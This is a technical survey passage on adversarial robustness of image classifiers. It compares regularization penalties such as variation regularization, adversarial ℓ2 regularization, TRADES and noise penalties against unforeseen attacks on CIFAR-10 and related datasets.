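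Zhang and colleagues measured both effects with TRADES, a related penalty, on CIFAR-10. They raised the weight of the penalty from 0.1 to 5:

| Weight of the penalty | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 64.78 points |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 34.15 points |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 31.08 points |

Between the first and last rows, the difference between clean and robust accuracy shrank by 33.7 points, of which 24.1 came from higher robust accuracy and 9.6 from lower clean accuracy. Between weights of 3 and 5, about two-thirds of the reduction came from lower clean accuracy. On handwritten digits, the same increase in weight from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only 0.25 points, so the loss depends heavily on the task.

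### Adversarial ℓ2 regularization

The theorem suggests penalizing the logit shift during training. Dai and colleagues call this adversarial ℓ2 regularization (ALR). For a batch of m pictures and a known threat model C, the penalty is

ALR(h, C) = (1/m) · Σᵢ max over x′ in C(xᵢ) of ‖h(x′) − h(xᵢ)‖₂

and the developer minimizes

adversarial training loss + λ · ALR(h, C)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The inner maximum needs a search like the one that finds adversarial examples, except that it maximizes the distance between logits instead of the classification loss. The penalty itself does not use the correct label.

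Variation regularization (VR), the penalty from the 2022 paper, searches for two altered pictures whose logits are as far apart as possible. ALR fixes one of the two at the clean picture. If x belongs to its own threat model, VR could also choose x as one of its pair, so it is at least as large as ALR. The triangle inequality gives the other limit:

ALR ≤ VR ≤ 2 · ALR

Both extremes occur. VR is twice ALR for a linear network and an ℓ2 ball, ignoring the limits on pixel brightness, because the attacker can move the output equally far in opposite directions. The two penalties are equal if the network's only output is the average brightness and the attacker can only brighten the picture, because the clean picture then gives the lowest output.

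The lower bound fails if the threat model excludes the clean image. For example, an attacker who must paste a fixed sticker in a fixed place can produce only one version of each image. VR is then zero because there is no second version to compare, while ALR still measures how far the sticker moves the logits.

An earlier method, adversarial logit pairing, also penalizes the ℓ2 distance between the clean and altered logits. According to Zhang and colleagues, it measures this distance at the image with the highest classification loss, without searching for the largest distance. Step 3 of the proof of Theorem 3.1 also uses the distance at the highest-loss image, so with a perfect search, the logit-pairing distance would give a tighter bound than ALR. ALR limits changes to the logits in every direction, including changes that do not currently raise the loss.

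### The difference from TRADES

Zhang and colleagues designed TRADES to keep a model's output on an altered picture close to its output on the clean one. The usual form minimizes

cross-entropy on x + (1/λ) · max over x′ of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )

where p(x) is the list of class probabilities for x. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly the second list of probabilities predicts outcomes drawn from the first. The classification term uses only clean pictures, whereas ALR adds its penalty to adversarial training, which already uses altered ones. In TRADES a larger λ also means a weaker penalty, the reverse of its role in ALR.

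The two penalties can rank the same changes very differently. The table gives three changes to the logits of a two-class model.

| Logits on x | Logits on x′ | ℓ2 distance | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (10, 0) | (6, 0) | 4 | 0.002 |
| (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | 4 | 1.52 |
| (2, 0) | (5, 3) | 4.24 | 0 |

In the first row, the model still assigns almost all the probability to the same class, so KL is close to zero. In the second row, the predicted class changes. In the third row, both logits rise by three, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, but ALR penalizes this change most. A low KL divergence therefore does not guarantee a small logit shift, so Theorem 3.1 does not apply directly to TRADES.

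Zhang and colleagues proved a separate theorem for TRADES in the two-class case. It bounds robust error directly, using the clean loss and a penalty on the disagreement between the model's outputs on clean and altered inputs. The penalty and the error are both defined for the same threat model, so the theorem gives no bound for attacks outside it.

### The shift under an unknown attack

During initial training, the developer can lower R(known) but cannot measure R(unknown). Theorem 3.1 contains both terms, but it does not imply that lowering R(known) also lowers R(unknown). The two-unit network that was a counterexample to the expansion function is also a counterexample to this implication, because its ALR over the source is zero.

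In the tighter version, when the unknown attack has the higher loss, which is the case that worries a developer, the bound is M₁ · R(unknown) + D. This bound does not include the shift under the known attack, so penalizing that shift lowers only an unnecessary term in Theorem 3.1.

If an expansion function s exists, the 2022 corollary also limits the rise in cross-entropy in terms of ALR. VR is at most twice ALR and s is increasing, so the rise is at most √2 · s(2 · ALR), where ALR is averaged over the whole data distribution. This gives ALR the same theoretical support as VR, but both rely on an unproven assumption about neural networks. The case for using ALR against unforeseen attacks therefore rests on experiments, in which it often improves robustness.

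The theorem is more useful after the developer learns about the new attack. The developer can then measure both shifts, and penalizing both lowers the whole bound. If the developer penalizes only the new attack's shift during fine-tuning, the shift under the old attack can still grow.

### Which losses and samples the theorem covers

The theorem needs a loss that is both Lipschitz and bounded. Cross-entropy is Lipschitz, but it is unbounded because the probability of the correct class can be arbitrarily close to zero. Cianfarani acknowledges this and points out that the loss that counts errors is bounded. However, that loss is not Lipschitz, so the theorem does not directly apply to it with D = 0.006.

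There are two ways around this. If a network's logits never differ by more than 20 on any image, its ten-class cross-entropy is at most about 22.2, which raises D to 0.13. Alternatively, the cross-entropy can be divided by 0.69 and capped at 1. This capped loss equals 1 on every error, so its average is at least the error rate. It is Lipschitz with M₁ of about 2.04, and D stays at 0.006.

The proof also has a small gap in its use of Hoeffding's inequality. The difference between two losses that each lie between 0 and M₂ can range from −M₂ to M₂, but the proof uses a range of only M₂. As written, the argument supports a sampling term of 2D, or 0.012 in the example. The theorem still holds when both threat models contain the clean picture, because the tighter version compares the loss under C₁ with the loss on clean pictures, and that difference is never negative.

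A larger problem is that a trained network depends on its training pictures. Hoeffding's inequality, as Nern and colleagues state, requires a fixed function, meaning a model chosen without looking at the sample. A trained network could have perfectly flat logits around all 50,000 training pictures and still be fragile around every new one. The formula would then limit the gap to 0.006 when the real gap was close to 1. Neither the appendix proof nor Cianfarani's later version has a term for this dependence.

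Milder forms of this failure are common. In one adversarial training run, Cianfarani found that the loss on altered validation pictures began to rise after about 30 passes through the data, while the training loss kept falling. A developer can avoid the problem by measuring the shifts on pictures not used to train or choose the model. With the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, D is 0.014 for a loss capped at 1. Nern and colleagues also give a version that has no sampling term and doesn't require a capped loss, but it covers only the pictures in the sample.

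### The gap during fine-tuning

A model can have no gap and still have a high loss, as the constant classifier showed. Dai and colleagues observed the opposite case, in which the gap grew while the model improved. They fine-tuned ℓ2-robust networks against StAdv for 25 passes through the data, with and without regularization. The gap between union loss and clean loss correlated with the summed logit shifts, and both were much lower with regularization. The gap still widened in every run. With regularization, clean loss fell faster than union loss, whereas without it, clean loss fell while union loss rose. The size of the gap alone was therefore not enough to tell these two outcomes apart.

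The theorem also compares two attacks on one model, while forgetting is the change in loss under one attack from the model before fine-tuning to the model after it. Dai and colleagues note that their results do not extend to comparisons between models. If the fine-tuned model has a low loss on the new attack and a small gap between the old and new attacks, its loss on the old attack must also be low, but the theorem does not guarantee that fine-tuning will achieve either condition.

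## Experiments that add variation regularization to adversarial training

Nobody has proved that expansion functions exist for neural networks, so only experiments can show whether lowering variation over the source threat model helps against others. In the 2022 paper that introduced the theory, Dai and colleagues trained image classifiers with and without the penalty and tested both against threat models left out of training. The penalty made the networks more robust to most of these attacks, but their accuracy under attack was usually still low.

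### The objective and the search

Adversarial training with variation regularization (AT-VR) minimizes the following average over n training pictures:

(1/n) · Σᵢ [ max over x′ in S(xᵢ) of ℓ(f(x′), yᵢ) + λ · max over x′, x″ in S(xᵢ) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂ ]

The first term is the ordinary adversarial training loss. The second is the variation over the source S, measured on the training images and weighted by λ. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary adversarial training.

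For an ℓp ball, the second maximum needs a version of PGD that moves two points at once:

1. Start x₁ and x₂ at different random points in the ball around the picture. If they started at the same point, their distance would be zero and the gradient would give no direction.
2. Compute the distance v = ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ and its gradient with respect to each point.
3. Move both points a small step in the direction that increases v, and move either one back into the ball if it has left.
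4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, ten times in the main experiments, and use the final v as the penalty.

The search doesn't use the correct label. Suppose it finds two altered versions of a cat picture with logits (5, 1) and (2, 1), where the first logit is for "cat". The network classifies both correctly, but their logits are 3 apart, so with λ = 0.5 the penalty adds 1.5 to the loss.

In most experiments the penalty acts on the logits. Dai and colleagues also penalized the features that enter the final fully connected layers and found similar trends.

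### Networks, sources and targets

The experiments used CIFAR-10, the hundred-class CIFAR-100, and ImageNette, a ten-class set of larger photographs. The networks were ResNet-18, the larger WideResNet-28-10 and the older VGG-16. Each network trained against one source attack, with perturbations limited to either an ℓ2 norm of 0.5 or an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255.

Every target was the union of the source and a new threat model, as the theory requires. The new threat models were an ℓ∞ ball of radius 12/255, an ℓ2 ball of radius 1, StAdv and ReColor. Dai and colleagues used AutoAttack to measure robustness in the ℓp balls. The union accuracy in the table below is accuracy under the source and all four new attacks together. Each cell gives the accuracy in percent without the penalty, then with it.

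| Data and network | Source | λ | Clean | Source attack | StAdv and source | Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ℓ2 | 1 | 88.49 → 85.21 | 66.65 → 67.38 | 0.76 → 34.40 | 0.33 → 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ℓ∞ | 0.5 | 82.83 → 72.91 | 47.47 → 48.84 | 4.38 → 18.62 | 2.48 → 12.59 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | ℓ∞ | 0.7 | 85.93 → 72.73 | 49.86 → 49.94 | 2.28 → 25.33 | 1.10 → 14.72 |
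| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 79.67 → 77.80 | 44.36 → 45.42 | 7.31 → 10.57 | 4.35 → 6.83 |
| ImageNette, ResNet-18 | ℓ2 | 1 | 88.94 → 85.22 | 84.99 → 83.08 | 1.27 → 18.04 | 0.00 → 6.80 |
| ImageNette, ResNet-18 | ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 80.56 → 78.01 | 49.63 → 50.80 | 34.27 → 42.37 | 25.68 → 31.82 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ℓ2 | 0.75 | 60.92 → 51.53 | 36.01 → 38.26 | 1.80 → 5.12 | 0.40 → 3.11 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ℓ∞ | 0.2 | 54.94 → 48.97 | 22.74 → 25.04 | 3.99 → 4.96 | 2.42 → 3.48 |

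In all eight comparisons, union accuracy rose by 1.1 to 13.6 percentage points and clean accuracy fell by 1.9 to 13.2 points. Accuracy under the source attack changed little and fell only for ImageNette with the ℓ2 source.

Each pair of models used the same network, data and source attack, so the comparison isolates the effect of the penalty. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds. With the ℓ2 source, the penalty raised mean union accuracy from 0.52% to 11.58%, with standard deviations below 0.4 points, so the gain is far larger than the variation between runs. Accuracy under StAdv varied more, with a mean of 33.70% and a standard deviation of 5.27 points. They did not repeat the other experiments because of the computation required, so the 1.1-point gain on CIFAR-100 is much less certain.

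They chose the version of each network with the highest robust accuracy on the test images. This probably inflates the reported figures slightly, but they did it both with and without the penalty, and it is unlikely to produce gains of ten points.

The absolute accuracies are low. A classifier that always predicts the same class gets 10% on CIFAR-10, so 11.77% and 14.72% are only slightly better than that, and VGG-16's 6.83% is worse. The penalty can help much more against a single new attack. When the developers of the ℓ2-trained ResNet-18 first learn of StAdv, their loss on known attacks, measured as error rate, would be 0.656 with the penalty and 0.992 without it. So the penalty lowers the smallest δ_unknown they could meet, but nearly two-thirds of the images would still be vulnerable until they retrained.

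### Targets that did not improve

Variation regularization did not improve the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18's accuracy against ℓ2 attacks of radius 1. Accuracy fell from 24.94% to 24.38% in the main experiment, and the mean over three seeds stayed at about 24.6%. For WideResNet, penalties of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 slightly lowered accuracy against these attacks, and only the strongest penalty raised it, from 20.89% to 22.30%.

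This can happen, for example, when a feature is a weighted sum of pixel values. An ℓ∞ attacker can change such a feature in proportion to the sum of the absolute weights, while an ℓ2 attacker can change it in proportion to the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Replacing four weights of 0.5 with a single weight of 1 reduces the ℓ∞ attacker's effect from 2 to 1 but leaves the ℓ2 attacker's effect at 1, per unit of attack size. The penalty on the ℓ∞ source would then halve without any gain against ℓ2 attacks. It is unknown whether this happened inside the ResNet.

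Some of the other target attacks barely tested robustness. On ImageNette with the ℓ∞ source, adding the ℓ2 attack left accuracy the same as under the source alone. Each image has 150,528 values, so an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can reach an ℓ2 distance of about 12, far more than the ℓ2 attack's limit of 1.

The ReColor results are difficult to interpret. The regularized ℓ2-trained ResNet-18 has 67.30% accuracy under ReColor combined with the source attack in the main results, but 60.07% under ReColor alone in an appendix. Adding a second attack cannot raise accuracy, so the two tests must have differed. Union accuracy is also lower in the appendix, at 11.27% instead of 11.77% for this network and 13.26% instead of 14.72% for WideResNet. The main gains appear in both sets of results, but their exact size depends on the test.

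### The strength of the penalty

Dai and colleagues trained WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ source at five values of λ:

| λ | Clean | Source attack | StAdv and source | Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 85.93% | 49.86% | 2.28% | 1.10% |
| 0.1 | 84.82% | 50.42% | 5.54% | 3.42% |
| 0.3 | 83.47% | 51.19% | 15.00% | 9.81% |
| 0.5 | 80.43% | 51.16% | 21.05% | 12.06% |
| 0.7 | 72.73% | 49.94% | 25.33% | 14.72% |

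Union accuracy rises with each increase in the penalty weight λ, which is further evidence that the penalty causes the gain. But clean accuracy falls, and the trade-off worsens at larger λ. Going from no penalty to λ = 0.3 lowers clean accuracy by 2.5 points and raises union accuracy by 8.7, while going from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers clean accuracy by 7.7 points and raises union accuracy by only 2.7. Dai and colleagues suggest that the penalty forces a smoother boundary between classes, which may prevent the network from fitting some images.

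A developer has to choose λ without knowing the target attack. Choosing the value with the best accuracy under the source attack would give λ = 0.3 here, with a union accuracy of 9.81%. This is about two-thirds of the highest union accuracy in the table, with a small loss of clean accuracy.

The penalty also changed the losses in the way the theory predicts. For an ℓ2-trained ResNet-18, it raised the cross-entropy on the source from 0.64 to 0.85 but lowered it under StAdv from 12.26 to 2.10. Dividing all logits by a constant could also lower a very high loss, but it would leave robust accuracy unchanged, so it cannot explain the higher robust accuracy.

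A smaller gap between source and target loss did not always mean a lower target loss. An ℓ∞-trained network had a loss of 0.93 on both the source and its union with the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5, so there was no gap to close. Adding the penalty raised both losses to about 1.27.

### Tests with other attacks and training methods

To check whether the penalty merely disrupted the gradients that attacks use, Dai and colleagues reported what each stage of AutoAttack added for the regularized ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. Square Attack, which does not use gradients, succeeded on no images that the three gradient-based attacks had missed. This is good evidence that disrupted gradients do not explain the ℓp results, but it is weaker evidence for StAdv, where the gains were largest, because AutoAttack does not search for spatial changes.

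Further tests on the same two networks used elastic warps, changes to compressed JPEG data, and Wasserstein attacks, which move brightness between nearby pixels. Regularization raised accuracy in every case. With the ℓ2 source, for example, accuracy rose from 13.49% to 25.67% under elastic warps and from 6.42% to 21.75% under one kind of JPEG attack. The benefit therefore extends beyond the four attacks in the main experiments, although the tests cover only one network design on one data set.

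The penalty also worked when TRADES replaced ordinary adversarial training. The union accuracy of an ℓ2-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 rose from 1.00% to 14.67%, while clean accuracy fell from 86.79% to 79.81% and accuracy against the source attack fell by about four points.

With ReColor as the source, the penalty corrected a different problem. The ordinary network had learned to resist a weak search instead of the whole threat model. Its accuracy was 86.62% when ReColor searched for 10 steps, as in training, but only 39.11% when it searched for 100. The penalty raised accuracy under the 100-step attack to 72.92%, but it helped little against the other threat models together, as union accuracy rose only from 0.00% to 0.17%.

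Dai and colleagues also trained networks directly on the target attacks, using whichever had the highest loss for each image, which gives a rough idea of what is possible. In most cases, this led to much higher union accuracy than regularizing without knowing the attacks in advance. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 reached 27.23%, compared with 11.27% for the ℓ2-trained network with the penalty in the same evaluation, and VGG-16 reached 26.12%, compared with 5.38%. WideResNet was an exception, with only 4.98% after training on all attacks, possibly because this training lasted 100 passes through the data instead of 200.

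### Perceptual adversarial training

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) introduced perceptual adversarial training (PAT), which trains on altered pictures within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original. LPIPS compares the internal activations that two pictures produce in a neural network, and it matches human judgements of similarity better than ℓ2 distance does.

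PAT-VR uses the AT-VR objective with this LPIPS ball as the source:

max over x′ of ℓ(f(x′), y) + λ · max over x′, x″ of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂

where x′ and x″ must each be within LPIPS distance ε of x. Moving a point back into an LPIPS ball is difficult, so the search for the most distant pair subtracts a charge from the objective whenever a point leaves the ball. The charge grows during the search, which pushes the points back towards the allowed region.

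Dai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them with ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, ℓ2 changes of 1, StAdv and ReColor. The union in this table covers those four attacks but not LPA, which searches an LPIPS ball of radius 0.5.

| Training ε | λ | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | StAdv | Union | LPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | 86.6% | 38.8% | 44.3% | 5.8% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
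| 0.5 | 0.05 | 86.9% | 34.9% | 40.6% | 9.4% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 85.1% | 31.4% | 37.1% | 44.9% | 24.9% | 29.7% |
| 1 | 0 | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 72.5% | 29.4% | 35.1% | 61.8% | 28.8% | 30.8% |

At ε = 0.5, the penalty raised union accuracy from 2.1% to 24.9%, while clean accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. Almost all of the gain came from higher accuracy under StAdv, and accuracy under the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks fell by about seven points each. The result also compares well with training on the four attacks directly. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on whichever attack had the highest loss and reached 21.4% union accuracy and 84.0% clean accuracy.

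At ε = 1, union accuracy was 28.8% with the penalty and 27.8% without it. Dai and colleagues took the lower figure from Laidlaw and colleagues' paper instead of training their own comparison network. A one-point difference between single networks from two research groups is too small to attribute to the penalty. The wider LPIPS ball already provided most of the robustness to StAdv, so the penalty could add less.

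The large gains under LPA are a different kind of result because LPA counts as a foreseen attack in the 2022 framework. It searches the same type of ball used in training, at the same radius or a smaller one. The gains suggest that PAT's fast training search had left many adversarial examples inside the source threat model, and that the penalty removed some of them.

A broader test, *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023), found that variation regularization gave little advantage in the worst case. It scored each model's accuracy under an attack as a percentage of the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on that attack. PAT-VR's lowest score across 180 combinations of attack and strength was 3.30%. This was the best worst-case score of the 16 models, but only slightly higher than PAT's 3.04%.

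### Expansion functions in trained networks

Because AT-VR succeeded, Dai and colleagues suggested that expansion functions exist between the threat models they tested. To look for them, they measured source and target variation in ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. For each source, they trained 15 networks with various penalties. They saved each network every ten passes through the data, along with its best version, for a total of 315 checkpoints per source. They then found the lowest line through the origin that lay on or above all the points.

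The slopes of these lines can be recovered from the losses they predicted with Corollary 4.4, by dividing the predicted rise in loss by √2 times the source variation:

| Source | Added to the target | Slope, approximately |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ∞, 16/255 | 1.7 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 1.0 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | StAdv | 1.3 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 16 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ2, 1 | 1.1 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | StAdv | 14 |

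The slopes from the ℓ∞ source are small, so low variation over that source went with low variation over all three targets. The slopes from the ℓ2 source differ from what a linear network would give. Doubling the ℓ2 radius would double a linear network's variation, giving a slope of 2, but the fitted slope is only 1.1. The slope from the ℓ2 source to the ℓ∞ ball is 16, although it could be at most 3.48 for a linear network. Nonlinearity in real networks could explain both figures, but so could a search that missed much of the variation inside the ℓ2 balls.

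A fitted line does not prove that an expansion function exists. Any finite set of networks with positive source variation has such a line, because its slope can be set to the largest ratio of target to source variation. Only the slope is therefore informative. The line need not hold for other networks, such as ones nearly as sharp as the two-unit counterexample. The 315 checkpoints are also far from independent, since they come from 15 training runs. Because a gradient search can underestimate variation, even these networks may lie above the line.

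The slope also depends on training. In 300 ResNet-18 networks with random parameters, the slopes to the ℓ∞ targets were smaller than in the trained networks, so another training method might produce steeper slopes. With StAdv as the source, a straight line fitted poorly because target variation rose steeply when source variation was close to zero. The penalty pushes networks towards this region, where a small source variation gives less assurance about the target. Two years later, in *Position*, Dai, Xiang and colleagues still saw little theoretical understanding of when robustness carries over to unforeseen attacks.

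### Training cost

AT-VR takes up to three times as much computation as ordinary adversarial training. With ten PGD steps, ordinary training computes ten gradients per image to find an adversarial example. Finding the two points used in the variation penalty takes another ten gradients each, for a total of 30.

Most of this extra computation may be avoidable for the ℓ2 source. Dai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with one step in each search, which needs only three gradients per image. The model's union accuracy was 10.09%, compared with 11.77% for the ten-step version and 0.33% for ordinary ten-step training. One step did not work well for the ℓ∞ source, because one-step adversarial training performs poorly there. In their 2025 experiments, they kept ten steps for the adversarial examples and used one for the penalty, which reduces the total to 12 gradients per image.

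## Experiments that compare regularizers over many unseen attacks

The 2022 experiments compared networks with and without variation regularization (VR), mostly on four new attacks. In 2025, Dai and colleagues compared VR with three other penalties on 12 attacks, 11 of which the network had not trained on. Every penalty raised union accuracy, but none raised it above 8.4%. The penalty with the highest union accuracy also reduced accuracy under the known attack the most.

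### Penalties that use random noise

VR and adversarial ℓ2 regularization (ALR) both search for altered pictures that move the logits as far as possible. Dai and colleagues also tried two cheaper penalties, which skip the search and measure how far random noise moves the logits. For a batch of m pictures, both have the form

(1/m) · Σᵢ ‖h(xᵢ + n) − h(xᵢ)‖₂

Uniform regularization (UR) draws each value of the noise n from a uniform distribution between −σ and σ, while Gaussian regularization (GR) draws it from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Either penalty needs only one noisy copy of each picture. ALR takes longer, even with a single search step. It increased training time for an ℓ2 network from 8.35 to 11.15 hours in one of the paper's timings and from 8.68 to 17.17 hours in another.

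For a linear model, GR is a weaker version of ALR. Suppose a logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights w. An ℓ2 attacker with radius 0.5 can shift it by up to 0.5 · ‖w‖₂. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.2, the value in these experiments, shifts it by about 0.16 · ‖w‖₂ on average. Both penalties therefore shrink ‖w‖₂.

Real networks are nonlinear, so it matters where each penalty measures the shift. ALR measures it in the worst direction close to the picture, while GR measures it in random directions much further away. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, GR's noise with σ = 0.2 moves a CIFAR-10 picture an ℓ2 distance of about 11, more than 20 times the attacker's limit. For UR the paper gives σ = 2, which is probably on another scale, since noise of that size would exceed the whole range of brightness.

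### Twelve attacks on CIFAR-10

Dai and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-10 networks against either ℓ2 changes of 0.5 or ℓ∞ changes of 8/255. They tested each network under 12 attacks: these two, StAdv, ReColor, and the eight core attacks of ImageNet-UA at medium strength. They chose each network's checkpoint using only its accuracy under the attack it was trained against. The average and the union in the table cover all 12 attacks, including the one used in training.

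| Source | Penalty | Clean | Source attack | StAdv | ReColor | Glitch | Average | Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ2 | None | 91.08% | 70.02% | 0.79% | 33.69% | 80.30% | 44.25% | 0.10% |
| ℓ2 | VR, λ = 0.2 | 89.99% | 70.38% | 13.41% | 48.99% | 80.07% | 48.94% | 5.40% |
| ℓ2 | ALR, λ = 0.5 | 89.57% | 70.29% | 17.44% | 51.04% | 79.66% | 48.92% | 5.94% |
| ℓ2 | UR, λ = 5 | 88.34% | 66.66% | 26.22% | 60.22% | 77.60% | 49.16% | 6.23% |
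| ℓ2 | GR, λ = 0.5 | 86.89% | 68.19% | 16.54% | 58.32% | 76.99% | 49.33% | 4.18% |
| ℓ∞ | None | 85.53% | 50.98% | 6.34% | 56.27% | 75.94% | 48.66% | 1.31% |
| ℓ∞ | VR, λ = 0.2 | 82.58% | 51.53% | 18.98% | 62.12% | 71.72% | 50.50% | 5.08% |
| ℓ∞ | ALR, λ = 0.5 | 83.18% | 51.47% | 19.50% | 61.02% | 73.57% | 50.02% | 5.52% |
| ℓ∞ | UR, λ = 5 | 78.04% | 40.59% | 42.25% | 70.00% | 67.08% | 51.63% | 8.36% |
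| ℓ∞ | GR, λ = 0.5 | 80.65% | 46.12% | 34.57% | 70.49% | 70.73% | 52.06% | 6.28% |

With the ℓ2 source, VR, ALR and UR are within a point of each other on union accuracy, which is too close to rank them. Each row is a single result, and such results can vary a lot. For example, the unregularized ℓ2 network has 33.69% accuracy under ReColor in this experiment and 44.94% in another from the same paper. The evidence that the penalties help at all is much stronger, because union accuracy rose in all eight comparisons.

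The table also doesn't compare the penalties at equal cost, because UR had a large weight and lost more clean accuracy. At a lower weight, its clean accuracy is closer to that of ALR:

| Source | Penalty | Clean | Source attack | Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ2 | ALR, λ = 0.5 | 89.57% | 70.29% | 5.94% |
| ℓ2 | UR, λ = 2 | 89.45% | 69.44% | 3.21% |
| ℓ∞ | ALR, λ = 0.5 | 83.18% | 51.47% | 5.52% |
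| ℓ∞ | UR, λ = 2 | 81.97% | 48.24% | 4.97% |

ALR does better in both pairs, so UR's lead in the main comparison seems to come from a heavier penalty. A heavier ALR penalty might do better still. With λ = 1 and the ℓ2 source, an ALR network reached 31.27% union accuracy over ℓ2, ℓ∞, StAdv and ReColor, with clean accuracy of 89.43%. The UR network with λ = 5 has a union accuracy of at most 26.22% on those four attacks, because that is its accuracy under StAdv alone. UR's main advantage is that it takes little compute.

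### What noise improves and what it costs

With ℓ∞ as the source threat model, UR lowered accuracy under the known attack from 50.98% to 40.59%, while VR and ALR left it almost unchanged. VR and ALR flatten the logits at the worst points of the source threat model, where adversarial training also minimizes the loss. UR uses random noise, which rarely lands on such points, so a heavy UR penalty constrains the network without helping much against the known attack.

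The linear model suggests a further reason. An ℓ∞ attacker's effect grows with the sum of the absolute weights, but the noise penalty depends only on ‖w‖₂. If one feature has a single weight of 1 and another spreads the same ‖w‖₂ evenly over all 3,072 values, the noise penalty is the same for both, but the ℓ∞ attacker can move the second about 55 times as far. UR should therefore help more against ℓ2 attacks than against ℓ∞ attacks. It did with a lighter penalty (λ = 1), which raised the ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy under ℓ2 attacks from 59.36% to 63.66% and left its ℓ∞ accuracy at 50.72%.

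Noise regularization also improves robustness to pixel changes that the source attack never makes. Dai and colleagues trained networks on StAdv, which warps the image, and tested them against ℓ2 attacks. Accuracy was 5.48% without a penalty, 5.35% with ALR at λ = 0.5, and 38.42% with UR at λ = 2. ALR only reduces how much the logits vary across the warped images. UR also raised accuracy under StAdv from 56.22% to 71.03%, probably because training without a penalty had left many adversarial examples within the StAdv threat model, as it did with ReColor in the 2022 experiments.

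Most of the benefit in the main comparison was on two attacks, StAdv and ReColor. With the ℓ∞ source, UR added 35.9 points under StAdv and 13.7 under ReColor, but mean accuracy over the other nine unseen attacks fell by 0.4 points. The other three penalties changed that mean by less than half a point. The benefit was broader with the ℓ2 source, where mean accuracy over the nine attacks rose by about one to three points.

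Accuracy under Glitch, which shifts colour channels inside horizontal bars, fell in all eight comparisons, by 0.2 to 8.9 points. Glitch is a weak attack at this strength, so accuracy under it depends mostly on clean accuracy. With the ℓ∞ source, UR lowered clean accuracy by 7.5 points and accuracy under Glitch by 8.9 points, while ALR lowered each by 2.4 points. Most of the loss under Glitch therefore reflects the usual drop in clean accuracy from the penalty, and only a small part could be a new weakness to Glitch.

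Liu and Ojha (2025), in *RegMix*, combine random and adversarial changes in one penalty. For each picture they compute three lists of class probabilities: p for the clean picture, q for a randomly altered copy and r for an adversarial copy. They add to the training loss

α · KL(r ‖ q) + β · KL(q ‖ r) + γ · KL(r ‖ p)

with β and γ usually about half of α. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way beat the method it builds on by 1.38 points under ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 and by 1.25 points at 16/255. The larger ball is an unforeseen target in the strict sense, because it contains the source. It is also the mildest kind of new threat model, so the result gives little information about spatial or colour changes.

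### Union accuracy below ten percent

The best network in the main comparison has a union accuracy of 8.36%, which is worse than random guessing. On nearly 92% of the pictures, at least one of the 12 attacks fools it. An attacker who can try all 12 on each picture will almost always succeed, whether or not the network was trained with a regularization penalty.

A defender who learns of one new attack at a time is in a better position. Without a penalty, the ℓ∞-trained network's lowest accuracy was 6.34%, under StAdv. With UR it was 26.57%, under Pixel, which makes blocks of the picture coarser. If any single attack on the list could appear next, the smallest tolerated loss δ_unknown that the developer could promise is at least 0.937 without a penalty and at least 0.734 with UR. The union accuracy is much lower than 26.57% because different attacks succeed on different pictures, and it cannot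 rise as the list grows.

### Equal losses across several attacks

Developers who already know several attacks can compare the losses those attacks cause. Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, borrowed a method called Risk Extrapolation (REx) from research on models that face new kinds of data, which is also where the expansion function came from. The method aims for consistent performance across the training domains, in the hope that this will carry over to new ones. Here each attack is a domain. If L₁ to L_k are the average losses under k training attacks and L̄ is their mean, the developer minimizes

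L̄ + β · Var(L₁, …, L_k)

where Var is the variance and β sets the strength of the penalty. Differentiating this formula shows how it changes training. The loss under attack i gets a weight of

(1/k) · [ 1 + 2β · (Lᵢ − L̄) ]

With four losses of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 and β = 1, the weights are −0.125, 0.125, 0.375 and 0.625. Training concentrates on the hardest attack, and the negative weight pushes the lowest loss up. This explains why REx tends to reduce accuracy on clean images and under weak attacks.

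To check that attacks behave like separate domains, Ibrahim and colleagues trained a network to classify images into nine kinds of input. It was right 45.1% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

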